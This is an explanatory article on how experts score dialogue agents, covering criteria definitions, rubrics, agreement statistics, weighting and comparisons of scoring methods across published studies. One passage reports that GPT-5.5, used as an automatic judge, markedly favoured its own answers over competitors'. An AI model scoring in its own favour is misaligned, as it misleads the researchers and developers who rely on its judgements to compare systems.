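# Expert scoring of dialogue agents: criteria, small samples and matched test questions

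## What is scored, by whom, and the numbers used as an example

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a tutoring program, a health-advice chatbot or a general assistant. Developers and researchers often need to know which of two agents is better. There is no answer key for a whole conversation, because many different conversations can be good, so experts often read the conversations and mark them on several qualities. The agents are then compared by their average marks. Among other things, a published average doesn't show how many conversations it is based on or whether both agents were given the same opening questions.

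The *system* is the agent being tested, meaning a model together with its prompt and settings. The definition includes the prompt because it can change the result a great deal. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers about mental health, once with no added instructions and once with a prompt that gave the user's age and put safety first. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9% with the added prompt.

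A *test question* is the opening question, task or scenario that starts a dialogue. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) defines a turn as one speaker's contribution, an exchange as two consecutive turns by different speakers, and a dialogue as several exchanges. All the exchanges that grow from one test question form a *dialogue group*, which counts as one independent observation however long it runs. Mock and colleagues expanded 106 scenarios written by clinicians into 983 versions by copying a conversation at a set point and continuing each copy with a different reply from the teenager. The copies share an opening, so a chatbot that misreads the scenario early carries the mistake into all of them. The team therefore calculated overall failure rates by scenario, counting a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any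 version.

A *criterion* is one quality that receives its own score, such as accuracy, relevance or empathy. The *scorer* is the person who gives the scores, and an expert scorer has professional knowledge of the subject or training in the scoring scheme. Studies differ in whom they count as experts. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives researchers at one institution as its example of trained experts, whereas *ConvoLearn* (2026) used 31 certified teachers to score tutoring dialogues. Knowledge can also vary within a panel of professionals. Of the eleven people with clinical experience who scored a therapy agent for *Mind Companion* (2026), two reported no prior knowledge of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, a form of psychotherapy on which the study questioned them. Scorers may talk to the system themselves, but the expert scorers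 in the studies below only read what it wrote to someone else.

### One study from start to finish

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, took all the usual steps and described them fully. Unusually, they compared the AI system with 17 human audiologists, specialists in hearing and balance, rather than with a second AI.

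The team first drew 60 test cases from published teaching material, half in Chinese and half in English, and kept them separate from the 73 cases used to build the AI. Network failures cut two of the human consultations short, which left 58 cases.

In the dialogues, a separate language model played the patient. It had the facts of the case but not the diagnosis, gave information only in reply to questions, and released a test result only if the audiologist requested that test by name. On each case, the AI and one human audiologist consulted this simulated patient in writing, with a limit of 30 turns. Because both used the same simulator, any gap between them could not be explained by one side having an easier patient.

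To hide which consultations came from the AI, the team removed names, timestamps and model labels from the 116 transcripts, standardised the formatting and gave each transcript a random identifier. No scorer saw the two consultations on one case back to back, and none knew what share of the transcripts came from the AI. A practised reader might still recognise a language model by its style.

Four practising audiologists scored the transcripts, two to each, after an hour's briefing that included three practice cases. Some had also supplied human consultations, and the team made sure that nobody scored their own. The written scoring guide, or rubric, had 21 criteria. Fourteen, such as the interpretation of hearing tests and the response to a patient's emotions, were graded, most of them from 1 to 5. The other seven were yes-or-no checks, such as whether the consultation avoided unsuitable treatments.

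For each transcript, the team averaged the two scorers' scores on each criterion, then averaged the graded criteria within each of three areas (history-taking, communication, and diagnosis and management), and then averaged the three areas into one composite score on a five-point scale. Averaging the scorers first matters because treating each score as a separate observation would make a study look larger than it is. *CPM-MultiAgent* (2026), in which twelve nursing experts scored simulated healthcare conversations, likewise averages the experts' scores within each conversation before calculating the mean and spread across conversations.

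In the final, case-by-case comparison, the AI averaged 4.30 and the human audiologists 2.96, and the AI had the higher composite score on all 58 cases. The gap was smaller on the seven yes-or-no checks, 6.46 against 5.39, and Li and colleagues found no significant difference on the absence of invented facts.

The AI's lead on all 58 cases is very unlikely to be luck, but it is less clear what that lead measures. The team had built the AI by repeatedly scoring it automatically on the same 21 criteria and revising it, while the human audiologists never saw those criteria. The team acknowledge that hiding the source of a transcript does not remove this advantage. Four of the seven authors also list an affiliation with a company, Orka Labs. The result is strong evidence that the AI did more of what the rubric lists, but weaker evidence that it was the better audiologist.

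The design used *matched questions*, meaning that every system gets the same test questions, so their scores can be compared question by question. *Side-by-side judgement*, in which the scorer sees two systems' outputs together and picks the better one, is a separate choice.

### Why people still score by hand

Language models now do much of the scoring. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed text-generation papers from four conferences. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used automatic judges, meaning language models instructed to score or compare outputs, and 43% used human evaluation. An automatic judge costs little and can score tens of thousands of dialogues, more than any panel of clinicians will get through.

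Researchers test an automated judge by comparing its scores with human ones. Mock and colleagues had 32,555 conversations to score. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of them, three to a conversation, without knowing which chatbot they were reading or what their colleagues had said. The team then tried two language models as judges and kept the one that agreed more often with the clinicians' majority, 91% of the time against 89%. Most of those agreements were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. How well the chatbot had responded was harder to judge. That check used 58 ratings, and agreement was more modest (0.66 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect). The very large automatic study therefore depends on a few dozen human judgements, and errors in them would affect many of its scores.

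Comparisons of automatic judges with experts do find problems. In *Mind Companion*, the automatic judge gave the therapy agent 6.65 for overall quality and the experts gave it 5.30, although both put the competitors in the same order. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from four systems and then gave three language models the same task. The models generally chose the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently. One of the models, GPT-5.5, markedly favoured its own answers, and its rankings were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the physicians'. Pooling the three models' judgements did not improve agreement with the physicians.

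Agreement also varies by criterion. In the studies that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, automatic judges agreed with human scores moderately well on overall quality but much less on fluency and coherence. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, concludes that physicians should remain the main reference and that an automatic judge should be checked against them on each criterion separately. By Yang and colleagues' count, however, only 16% of the 2025 papers reported any check of an automatic judge against people.

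Some qualities also call for a professional before scoring begins. Clinical judgment is needed to tell whether a chatbot has missed an indirect sign of suicide risk or slipped from support into diagnosis. The twelve clinicians who worked on *SAFE-Teen* had between 2 and 26 years of experience. They wrote the scenarios, said what a safe reply should contain, and helped to revise the criteria over eleven rounds. An automatic judge can apply such criteria afterwards, but people have to supply their content.

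Human scores are not good by default. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 recent papers that used human evaluation of longer generated texts. Among the papers that reported these figures, the medians were three scorers and 170 scored items. None of the 284 used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

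### Eight questions, two systems

All later calculations use the following invented numbers, which are small enough to check by hand. Two systems, A and B, each answer the same eight test questions. Experts score the dialogues from 1 to 5 on one criterion. Each entry is the mean of two experts' scores, so some entries end in .5.

| Test question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
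| 2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Mean** | **3.5** | **3.0** |
| **Variance** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

The *mean* is the ordinary average: A's eight scores add up to 28, and 28 divided by 8 is 3.5.

The *variance* measures how widely the scores scatter around their mean. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. For A, the sum is 7 and the divisor is also 7, so the variance is 1.0. B's scores are distributed differently but have the same variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the scores. It is also 1.0 for both systems, so a typical score lies about one point from its system's mean.

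*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one rises in exact proportion as the other falls, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise and fall in exact proportion. The correlation between A's and B's scores is 0.5. Both systems did well on question 2 and badly on question 8, as we would expect if some questions are harder than others. But the agreement is loose, since B got its best score on question 4 and A got only a middling one.

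*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. The rest is error, such as the effect of one scorer's mood or another's reading of the scale. In the audiology study, the reliability of the composite was 0.57 for a single scorer and 0.73 for the average of two, because averaging partly cancels the scorers' individual errors. Reliability cannot be calculated from the invented table, because it shows only the average for each pair of experts and not how far apart their scores were.

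High reliability does not prove that scorers are measuring the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) had scored on the same four criteria. On coherence, each panel's average score was reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, but the two panels' averages hardly correlated. An automatic judge correlated at about 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so whether it passed its check would depend on which panel it was compared with. Only the experts' scores separated the 16 summarising systems from one another, so only those scores were useful for ranking the systems. These were summaries rather than dialogues, and the experts had seen one another's first scores before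 settling their own, so part of the gap between the panels may come from procedure. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an average from a sample and the average that unlimited data would give. The eight questions in the table stand in for all the questions that users might put to A and B. Another eight would give somewhat different means, and the standard error estimates how much the means would vary from one set of eight to another. The standard deviation reflects the scatter of the data, while the standard error reflects the precision of the mean (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). Adding questions shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. The 2025 tutorial *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing the two among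 the most frequent mistakes in data entry. Readers of expert scoring studies can also confuse them, because a table may print either one after a "±" sign. *ToST* (2026), a comparison of five AI tutors, prints the standard deviation, which by itself does not show how precise the average is.

System A is ahead of System B by half a point. A scores higher on five of the eight questions, B scores higher on two, and they tie on one. A may be the better system, or these questions may happen to suit it. The means, variances and correlation are enough to work out how strongly the half-point difference supports A being better, first as if the two columns of scores came from unrelated questions, and then by comparing the scores question by question.

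## Choosing and defining the criteria

The invented scores above all use one criterion. Most real studies use several, because the question "was this a good conversation?" leaves each scorer to decide what counts. One scorer may reward a friendly tone while another marks the same conversation down for a factual error. If their overall marks differ, nobody can tell whether they noticed different things or weighed the same things differently. Scoring each criterion separately makes this clear and shows developers what to fix.

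Evaluators have to decide which qualities matter for the system, and then what a scorer should look at to judge each one. Even when they choose the right qualities, they can choose the wrong way to judge them. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, give efficiency as an example. For a customer-service chatbot, it usually means few turns or little time. But people who chat for company may want a longer conversation, so giving higher scores for fewer turns could favor the wrong system.

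A systematic review in the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology* covers 122 studies from a literature search that ended in December 2021. The studies set out to measure 109 different qualities, of which 72 appeared at least twice. Satisfaction and correctness were the most common.

### Many names for few qualities

Criteria with different names may describe the same quality. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, reviewed 20 papers on chatbots for open-ended conversation and found 21 differently worded criteria, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. When they compared the definitions, they found that relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness all meant whether a reply fitted what had gone before. One paper used "consistency" to mean being fluent and grammatical, whereas other researchers use it to mean not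 contradicting oneself.

After merging the duplicates, Finch and Choi proposed eight criteria: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (moving the conversation on to other topics) and overall quality. They left out factual correctness because only some chatbots are meant to supply facts. That is reasonable for small talk, but correctness would be one of the most important criteria for a chatbot that gives health advice.

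Researchers also have the opposite problem of using one name for several qualities. In a 2021 survey of chatbot research, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, nearly half of the criteria called "fluency" were really grammaticality or naturalness. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites an earlier count of 15 separate criteria under that word. The nine papers on fluency in Finch and Choi's sample also used four different scales (0–2, 0–3, 1–5 and 1–10), so an average of 2 could be a perfect score or a very poor one.

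Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that a shared criterion name can make two studies look comparable when they are not, and they propose standard names and definitions. When Yang and colleagues tried to sort the criteria in their sample of papers into an earlier version of this taxonomy, which had 111 entries, they had to add six more.

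A simpler safeguard is to record what each criterion refers to. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting such studies, includes questions about what type of quality the criterion assesses, whether it concerns the form of the output, its content or both, and what the scorer should compare the output with. A scorer can judge grammar from the reply alone, but also needs the user's message to judge relevance and knowledge from outside the dialogue to judge accuracy.

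A well-defined criterion may still be useless for comparing systems if they all get the same score on it. Finch and Choi found this problem when one of them scored 100 conversations from their own chatbot. Across overall quality scores from 1 to 5, average grammaticality stayed between 4.3 and 5.0, while average relevance rose from 1.9 to 4.3. Scores for emotional understanding stayed near the bottom of the scale because the developers had not tried to build it in. The same person gave the criterion scores and the overall score, which probably strengthened the link between relevance and overall quality. When the conversations were grouped by the users' own overall ratings instead, average relevance rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

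The criteria worth scoring also change as systems improve. Yang and colleagues report that dialogue researchers now use fluency and informativeness much less than they did in 2020, probably because modern language models do well on both. Braggaar and colleagues expect fluency to matter less and factual correctness to matter more. A small pilot with the actual systems will show which criteria still have scores that vary.

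### Writing a criterion that scorers can use

Few of the studies that Braggaar and colleagues reviewed defined their criteria, and some of the definitions were incompatible. One study asked users how "relevant/correct" an answer was, which doesn't tell them how to rate an answer that is relevant but wrong. Some studies measured "quality" by combining criteria that others report separately, such as fluency and consistency.

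A usable criterion has a written definition, a described example for each point on the scale, and a rule for when it does not apply. The definition should cover near misses as well as clear cases. ABC-Eval, the scoring scheme in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), is a good model. Its instructions for spotting antisocial replies list what counts, such as insulting the other speaker, and what does not, such as arguing in good faith. In one worked example, someone calls pizza the best food and the chatbot replies "You're crazy". The reply is not antisocial, because its likely purpose is to express an opinion.

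Described scale points matter because one person's 3 may be another's 4. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in automatic judges, gave its human scorers examples that deserved high and low scores on each criterion. Here is an invented scale for the relevance of a single reply, where the user has asked how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge:

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Answers the question, and everything else bears on it | Gives a storage time and explains how to cool the rice |
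| 4 | Answers the question but adds something unrelated | Gives a storage time, then lists varieties of rice |
| 3 | Answers only part of the question | Says that cooked rice does not keep long, but gives no time |
| 2 | Stays on the topic but leaves the question unanswered | Explains how to cook rice |
| 1 | Has nothing to do with the question | Recommends a film |
| Does not apply | The user has not asked for anything yet | The user has only said hello |

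A reply with the wrong storage time can still score 5 on this criterion, because the mistake belongs under accuracy. The guide should say so, or some scorers will mark the reply down on both criteria and others on only one.

Scorers may not be able to distinguish five levels on a rating scale. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had people compare machine-written replies with ones by professional scriptwriters. In paid pilots, participants found a five-point scale for similarity of style confusing, so the team cut it to three levels and explained each. The team settled on a yes-or-no question for whether a reply was reasonable, because scorers saw a reply as either making sense or not and could not consistently rank two replies that both did.

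The rule for when a criterion does not apply is easy to forget, and omitting it can distort the averages. Suppose that a user expresses emotion in only three of eight dialogues. In those three, System A scores 5 for empathy each time and System B scores 2, a gap of three points. If the scorers enter a neutral 3 for the other five dialogues, the averages become 3.75 and 2.63, and the gap shrinks to 1.1. Leaving those five blank keeps the gap at three points and makes clear that it rests on only three dialogues. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, builds the rule into its scoring by using one criterion, whether the reply includes meaningful information, to determine whether several later ones are scored.

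Some criteria are harder to judge than others, even when they are well defined. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), three crowdworkers scored each item in dialogues with recommender chatbots. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.61 for relevance but only 0.23 for whether the system aroused the user's interest. In *LoCar*, agreement was high on rule-like matters such as the correct use of honorifics, but lower on whether the assistant had asked for clarification appropriately, which was also a yes-or-no item but still required judgement.

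Narrower questions are usually easier to answer. The narrowest, such as whether the reply mentions a particular drug interaction, may apply to only one test question. But a narrow question may miss much of the quality it is meant to measure. Braggaar and colleagues make this criticism of how correctness is measured, because every study in their review that surveyed people about it used a single question. More questions would cover correctness better but take longer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes the same trade-off for definitions, since vague ones can lower agreement but well-specified evaluation costs more.

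### ABC-Eval: yes-or-no behaviours against ratings

Finch and colleagues tested whether scorers do better with many narrow yes-or-no questions than with a few broad ratings. Their method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), has 16 labels, and the scorer decides whether each one applies to each chatbot turn.

Ten of the labels are for faults. A turn may be uninterpretable, antisocial, unempathetic, irrelevant or repetitive. It may also ignore the user, or contradict common sense, established facts, or something the chatbot or the user said earlier. The other six are for turns that show empathy, use a fact correctly, follow up on the last turn, change the topic, state a preference, or share something about the chatbot's supposed life. A chatbot's score on a label is the proportion of its turns that have that label.

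The team chose four chatbots: Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. Undergraduates held 100 conversations with each on any topic they liked, which gave 400 dialogues averaging 30 turns. Paid annotators who had not taken part in the conversations then scored all of them in four ways:

- the 16 yes-or-no labels on each chatbot turn;
- ratings from 1 to 5 on each chatbot turn, using Finch and Choi's eight criteria;
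- ratings from 1 to 5 on the whole dialogue, using the same eight;
- side-by-side comparisons of two dialogues, again on the same eight.

The annotators had experience labelling language data but no particular professional specialty. For the yes-or-no labels, they trained on three practice conversations, with explanations of their mistakes, and only those who made few errors on the third could continue. Annotators received no such training for the ratings and comparisons, so any advantage of the yes-or-no labels may come partly from better preparation.

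To measure agreement, the team had a second person score 100 of the dialogues. Scorers agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on most of the ratings or comparisons. Ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable. Agreement may also depend on how many labels a scorer handles at once. It was 0.18 in the first pilot, where scorers handled four to nine labels at a time, and 0.49 in the second, where they handled one to four. Part of that rise came from a change of scorers. Among scorers with graduate-level education, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50, and the 0.39 is based on just two dialogues.

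The team next counted how many differences between chatbots each method could detect. Four chatbots make six pairs. For each criterion and pair, they tested whether the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce one so large if the two chatbots were equally good. "Rarely" meant less than 5% of the time, or less than 1% on a stricter test. Every method had the same amount of material, 32 dialogues per chatbot or 32 pairs of dialogues. Averaging their counts over the criteria in each method gives the following:

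| Method | Significant differences per criterion, out of 6 (5% level) | At the 1% level | Median scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels, each turn | 3.3 | 2.75 | 15.2 minutes |
| Ratings, each turn | 3.25 | 2.75 | 19.9 minutes |
| Ratings, whole dialogue | 2.25 | 1.0 | 2.8 minutes |
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4.4 minutes |

The reported times cover all of a method's criteria for one dialogue. The 15.2 minutes is for a shorter final list of labels, while all 16 labels took 25.6 minutes. The paper gives the 4.4 minutes for comparisons as a time per dialogue, but it appears to be the time for two dialogues, because the paper's cost estimate multiplies it by 200 pairs.

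On these averages, the yes-or-no format hardly beats ratings of the same turns. The larger gap is between scoring each turn and scoring the dialogue as a whole. That gap is probably exaggerated, because the turn-level tests appear to treat every turn as a separate observation, although the turns of one dialogue share a user and often a topic. Some of the 240 tests will also have been significant by chance.

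Labeling also takes longer than rating for the same number of dialogues. A scorer could rate about five whole dialogues in the time it takes to apply the final labels to one. Each dialogue also took about eight minutes to produce, and including that time lowers the ratio to about two to one. The study does not show which method would detect more differences in the same total time.

The strongest case for the labels is that they provided different information from one another. Finch and colleagues used each method's criteria together to predict the students' overall quality ratings of their own conversations, then removed criteria one by one. If removing a criterion made the prediction worse, that criterion had added information that the others did not. This was true of most of the labels with a strong link to quality, including those for self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance and lack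 of empathy. Turn ratings also did fairly well, but whole-dialogue ratings overlapped a great deal. Together, the labels also predicted the students' ratings better than any other method's criteria.

### What depends on the age of the chatbots

Finch and colleagues selected their four chatbots in October 2021. All four have long been superseded, so their error rates are now only of historical interest. About 15–20% of replies contained commonsense mistakes, and roughly one in ten ignored what the user had just said.

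The counts of significant differences depend on those rates, since a fault can distinguish two systems only if at least one of them commits it often enough. The antisocial label showed no differences at the 5% level because none of the four chatbots was offensive often enough. Many of the other faults may now be as rare. Subasic and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and found that scores on the yes-or-no item about whether a reply was reasonable varied little between them. Their scores for content and style distinguished older models from newer ones, but those scores are higher for replies that resemble one scriptwriter's. An older model that the team had trained on similar scripts scored about as well as GPT-5. A study of current systems would probably need labels for subtler faults, such as a confident answer to a question that called for a referral.

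The finding on agreement may hold up better, because it concerns how people read definitions. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, reports a similar pattern. Measured by Cohen's kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance, agreement between pairs of scorers was 0.38 to 0.51 on a yes-or-no judgement but only −0.02 to 0.23 on which of two replies was better. However, there were only three scorers, and they judged different things in the two tasks.

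Low chance-corrected agreement on a rating scale may reflect good systems rather than a bad scale, so comparisons with yes-or-no items need care. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), three experts judged short conversations about cyberbullying. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.51 on a yes-or-no question and very low on the rating scales, although they consistently gave high ratings. When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, the agreement expected by chance is so high that a few disagreements can make the corrected figure low.

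Every scoring method will also take longer now, because current assistants often write several paragraphs where these chatbots wrote a sentence or two. Turn-by-turn and whole-dialogue scoring may not have slowed by the same proportion, so the old ratios are a poor basis for planning a new study. But the overlap between whole-dialogue ratings does not seem to be limited to old chatbots. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found a strong halo effect in dialogues between two people.

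### Combining several criteria

The simplest total is an average with equal weights, but equal weights are still a choice, and that choice can decide which system wins. Suppose the table of eight questions shows accuracy scores, which average 3.5 for System A and 3.0 for System B, and the same dialogues average 3.2 and 4.0 for empathy. With equal weights, B wins by 3.50 to 3.35. If accuracy counts three times as much as empathy, A wins by 3.43 to 3.25. A leads whenever accuracy has more than about 62% of the weight. A study should therefore fix its weights before anyone sees the scores and report the separate averages as well.

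Researchers can also weight criteria without noticing. If relevance, appropriateness and coherence all measure the same quality, scoring them separately counts that quality three times. Averaging within areas first, as the audiology study did, prevents this but can give criteria in different areas unequal weights. If one of three areas has four criteria and another has six, each criterion counts for 1/12 of the total in the first area and 1/18 in the second. A criterion's influence also depends on the spread of its scores. If every system scores between 4.8 and 5.0 on a criterion, it has almost no influence on the ranking, whatever its official weight.

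An average also lets strengths make up for failures. A warm, fluent reply that recommends a dangerous dose could still earn a respectable average. Where that is unacceptable, the study can set a minimum safety score and fail any reply that falls below it.

A separate overall score lets the scorer decide how much each quality counts. It can reflect things that the criteria miss, and it takes little extra work. Finch and colleagues think that a whole-dialogue rating may be the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, and recommend adding behaviour labels to find specific weaknesses. But the scorer's weights remain unknown and may differ from the user's. When Finch and Choi compared their expert's overall ratings of the 100 conversations with those of the people who had held them, agreement was only 0.13 on Cohen's kappa. The expert gave the top score to three conversations, while the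 users gave it to 20.

The remaining option is to publish no total, as Finch and colleagues did for their labels. If one system is more accurate and the other more empathetic, readers can decide which quality they need more. This is the most informative option when the criteria rank the systems differently, but it does not help someone who must pick one system and has no view on which criterion matters most.

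Researchers sometimes hope that a total will also be much more precise than a single score, because it averages several measurements. How much it helps depends on how strongly the criteria are correlated. Suppose that there are *m* criteria, each with variance *v*, and that every two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum has two parts. The criteria's own variances contribute *mv*. Each criterion also rises and falls with the *m* − 1 others, which adds *rv* each time, or *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* in all. Dividing a sum by *m* divides its variance by *m*², so

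variance of the average = [*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*] / *m*² = *v* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / *m*.

With five criteria and a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier is (1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.76. If the five criteria were uncorrelated, it would be 0.20. The table gives the multiplier for other cases.

| Number of criteria | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
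| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The multiplier never falls below *r*, however many criteria there are, because averaging cannot remove what they all share. Unequal weights usually raise the multiplier slightly. If one of the five criteria has 60% of the weight and the others have 10% each, it is 0.82.

The formula does not show why the criteria are correlated. Harder test questions lower every score. A reply that misreads the question may be irrelevant, inaccurate and unhelpful all at once. The scorer may also have based all five scores on one overall impression. In each case, the fifth score adds little information to the first four.

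In the invented data, each system's scores have a variance of 1.0. If the experts had scored five criteria like this one, with correlations of 0.7 between them, the variance of the average would be 0.76, and the typical distance from the mean would fall only from 1.0 to 0.87 points. Each system would still have just eight independent observations. Scoring all five criteria on those eight questions would make a system's mean about as precise as scoring one criterion on ten or eleven questions.

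## Scoring one system at a time or two side by side, by turn or by whole dialogue

After settling the criteria, a study's designers must make three separate choices about what each score will be based on. The scorer can judge one system at a time or two side by side, score every turn or the whole dialogue, and hold the conversation or read one that someone else held.

Turn-by-turn scoring shows where a dialogue went wrong, but it can miss problems that span several turns, as when a tutor asks one sensible question after another and never gets to the lesson. A single score for the whole dialogue can reflect such problems, but it does not show which reply developers need to fix.

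Scoring only the first reply takes less work than scoring each turn or the whole dialogue, but it is riskier because systems can rank differently after more turns. *UserSWE* (2026) tested coding agents in conversations of up to eight turns and counted how many tasks each agent had solved by each turn. Of the four leading agents, GPT-6-Astra was last through the third turn and first by the eighth, though the four finished within six percentage points of one another.

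People who held a conversation know what they wanted from it and whether they got it, while a reader has to infer this from the transcript. But the reader can be a specialist, and several readers can score the same transcript. Agreement is hard to measure otherwise, because two people who each hold their own conversation may give different scores simply because the conversations differed. Smith and colleagues add that researchers can keep transcripts and compare them with those of later systems.

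### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues tried five methods, with paid crowdworkers as scorers, on four related chatbots of the BlenderBot generation (about 2021). BlenderBot3B, with 2.7 billion parameters, took part in every comparison. Each of its three opponents differed from it in one main respect:

- **Length:** the same model without a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens (word pieces) long.
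- **Size:** a model with 90 million parameters, trained on the same data.
- **Fine-tuning:** a model of the same size that had not had the final training on dialogue.

In every conversation each side spoke six times. The scorers answered three questions: which system they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human, and which was more interesting. The five methods were:

- **Side by side, each turn.** The scorer chats, sees one reply from each system at every turn and picks the better one. The conversation continues from the chosen reply.
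- **Side by side, whole dialogue.** The scorer reads two finished conversations, each between a person and a system, and picks the better system.
- **Side by side, self-chat.** The same, except that in each conversation a system talks to itself.
- **One system, each turn.** The scorer chats with one system and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- **One system, whole dialogue.** At the end of that same chat, the scorer rates the system from 1 to 5.

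The team expressed every result as a win rate for BlenderBot3B. For the methods that score one system at a time, they repeatedly drew a score for each system at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B scored higher.

| Comparison and question | Side by side, each turn | Side by side, whole dialogue | Side by side, self-chat | One system, each turn | One system, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
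| Length: preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length: humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length: interest | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size: preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size: humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Size: interest | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning: preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning: humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
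| Fine-tuning: interest | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

No method did best in every comparison. In the fine-tuning comparison, choosing between replies at each turn gave a win rate of 93% on preference, against 70% for choosing between whole dialogues. In the size comparison, whole-dialogue ratings did best, with 66% on humanness against 54% for side-by-side choices at each turn. The team plausibly suggests that people easily notice a nonsensical reply in the middle of a chat, that they notice a difference in length when two conversations are next to each other, and that a subtle difference may become clear only over a whole conversation.

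The 93% is partly due to how the team counted. They credited a system with a whole conversation if it won most of the turns, which magnifies any advantage. If one system wins each turn 70% of the time, independently of the other turns, it will win a majority of five turns 84% of the time. The team also left out the first turn because this generally raised the win rates. Counted turn by turn, the win rate is 82% without the first turn and 80% with it. That is still the highest figure for this comparison, but by a smaller margin.

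A high win rate also counts in a scoring method's favor only if BlenderBot3B really was better, as the team expected. This is least certain in the comparison on reply length, because seeing replies side by side may have helped scorers notice either better replies or longer ones.

Whole-dialogue ratings were less repeatable than most of the alternatives. Smith and colleagues divided each method's data into blocks of 45 minutes of scorers' time and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. Its standard deviation was 14 to 16 percentage points for whole-dialogue ratings, 8 to 11 for side-by-side choices at each turn and 6 to 9 for side-by-side self-chats. Whole-dialogue ratings varied more mainly because a scorer gives only one final rating per conversation, so each block contained few ratings. Counting only the winner of each conversation also leaves few results per block. It raised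 the variation for side-by-side choices at each turn to between 13 and 24 points, making the method that produced the 93% the least stable.

One-system scores also depended heavily on the day the team collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available. The team therefore ran all four chatbots at the same time. A study that compares a new system's scores with an old system's average from last year does not control for this effect.

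### The weight of the last few turns

The scorers who rated single systems judged every reply before giving a final rating, so Smith and colleagues could check which turns' ratings best matched the final one. Later turns generally had more weight. Psychologists call this a recency effect, and it is strongest when people judge immediately after the last item.

An earlier result supports this. *Tartan* (2018), a paper on a chatbot built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, describes a program trained to predict users' ratings from their conversations. Its typical error was 1.44 points when given only the first half of a conversation and 1.24 when given only the second. The paper rightly urges caution, because a breakdown that makes the user leave always comes at the end.

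Final ratings can also be higher or lower than the average of the turn ratings. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), people's enjoyment of talking to a robot averaged 3.92 when rated turn by turn and 4.50 when rated afterwards, though only four people took part.

A recency effect can be reasonable, since someone who wanted an answer may care most about whether they had it by the end. But a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice in its second reply should not score higher because it closes with kind words. Experts who read a transcript can at least go back to the second reply, and the scoring guide can include an instruction to note serious faults while reading.

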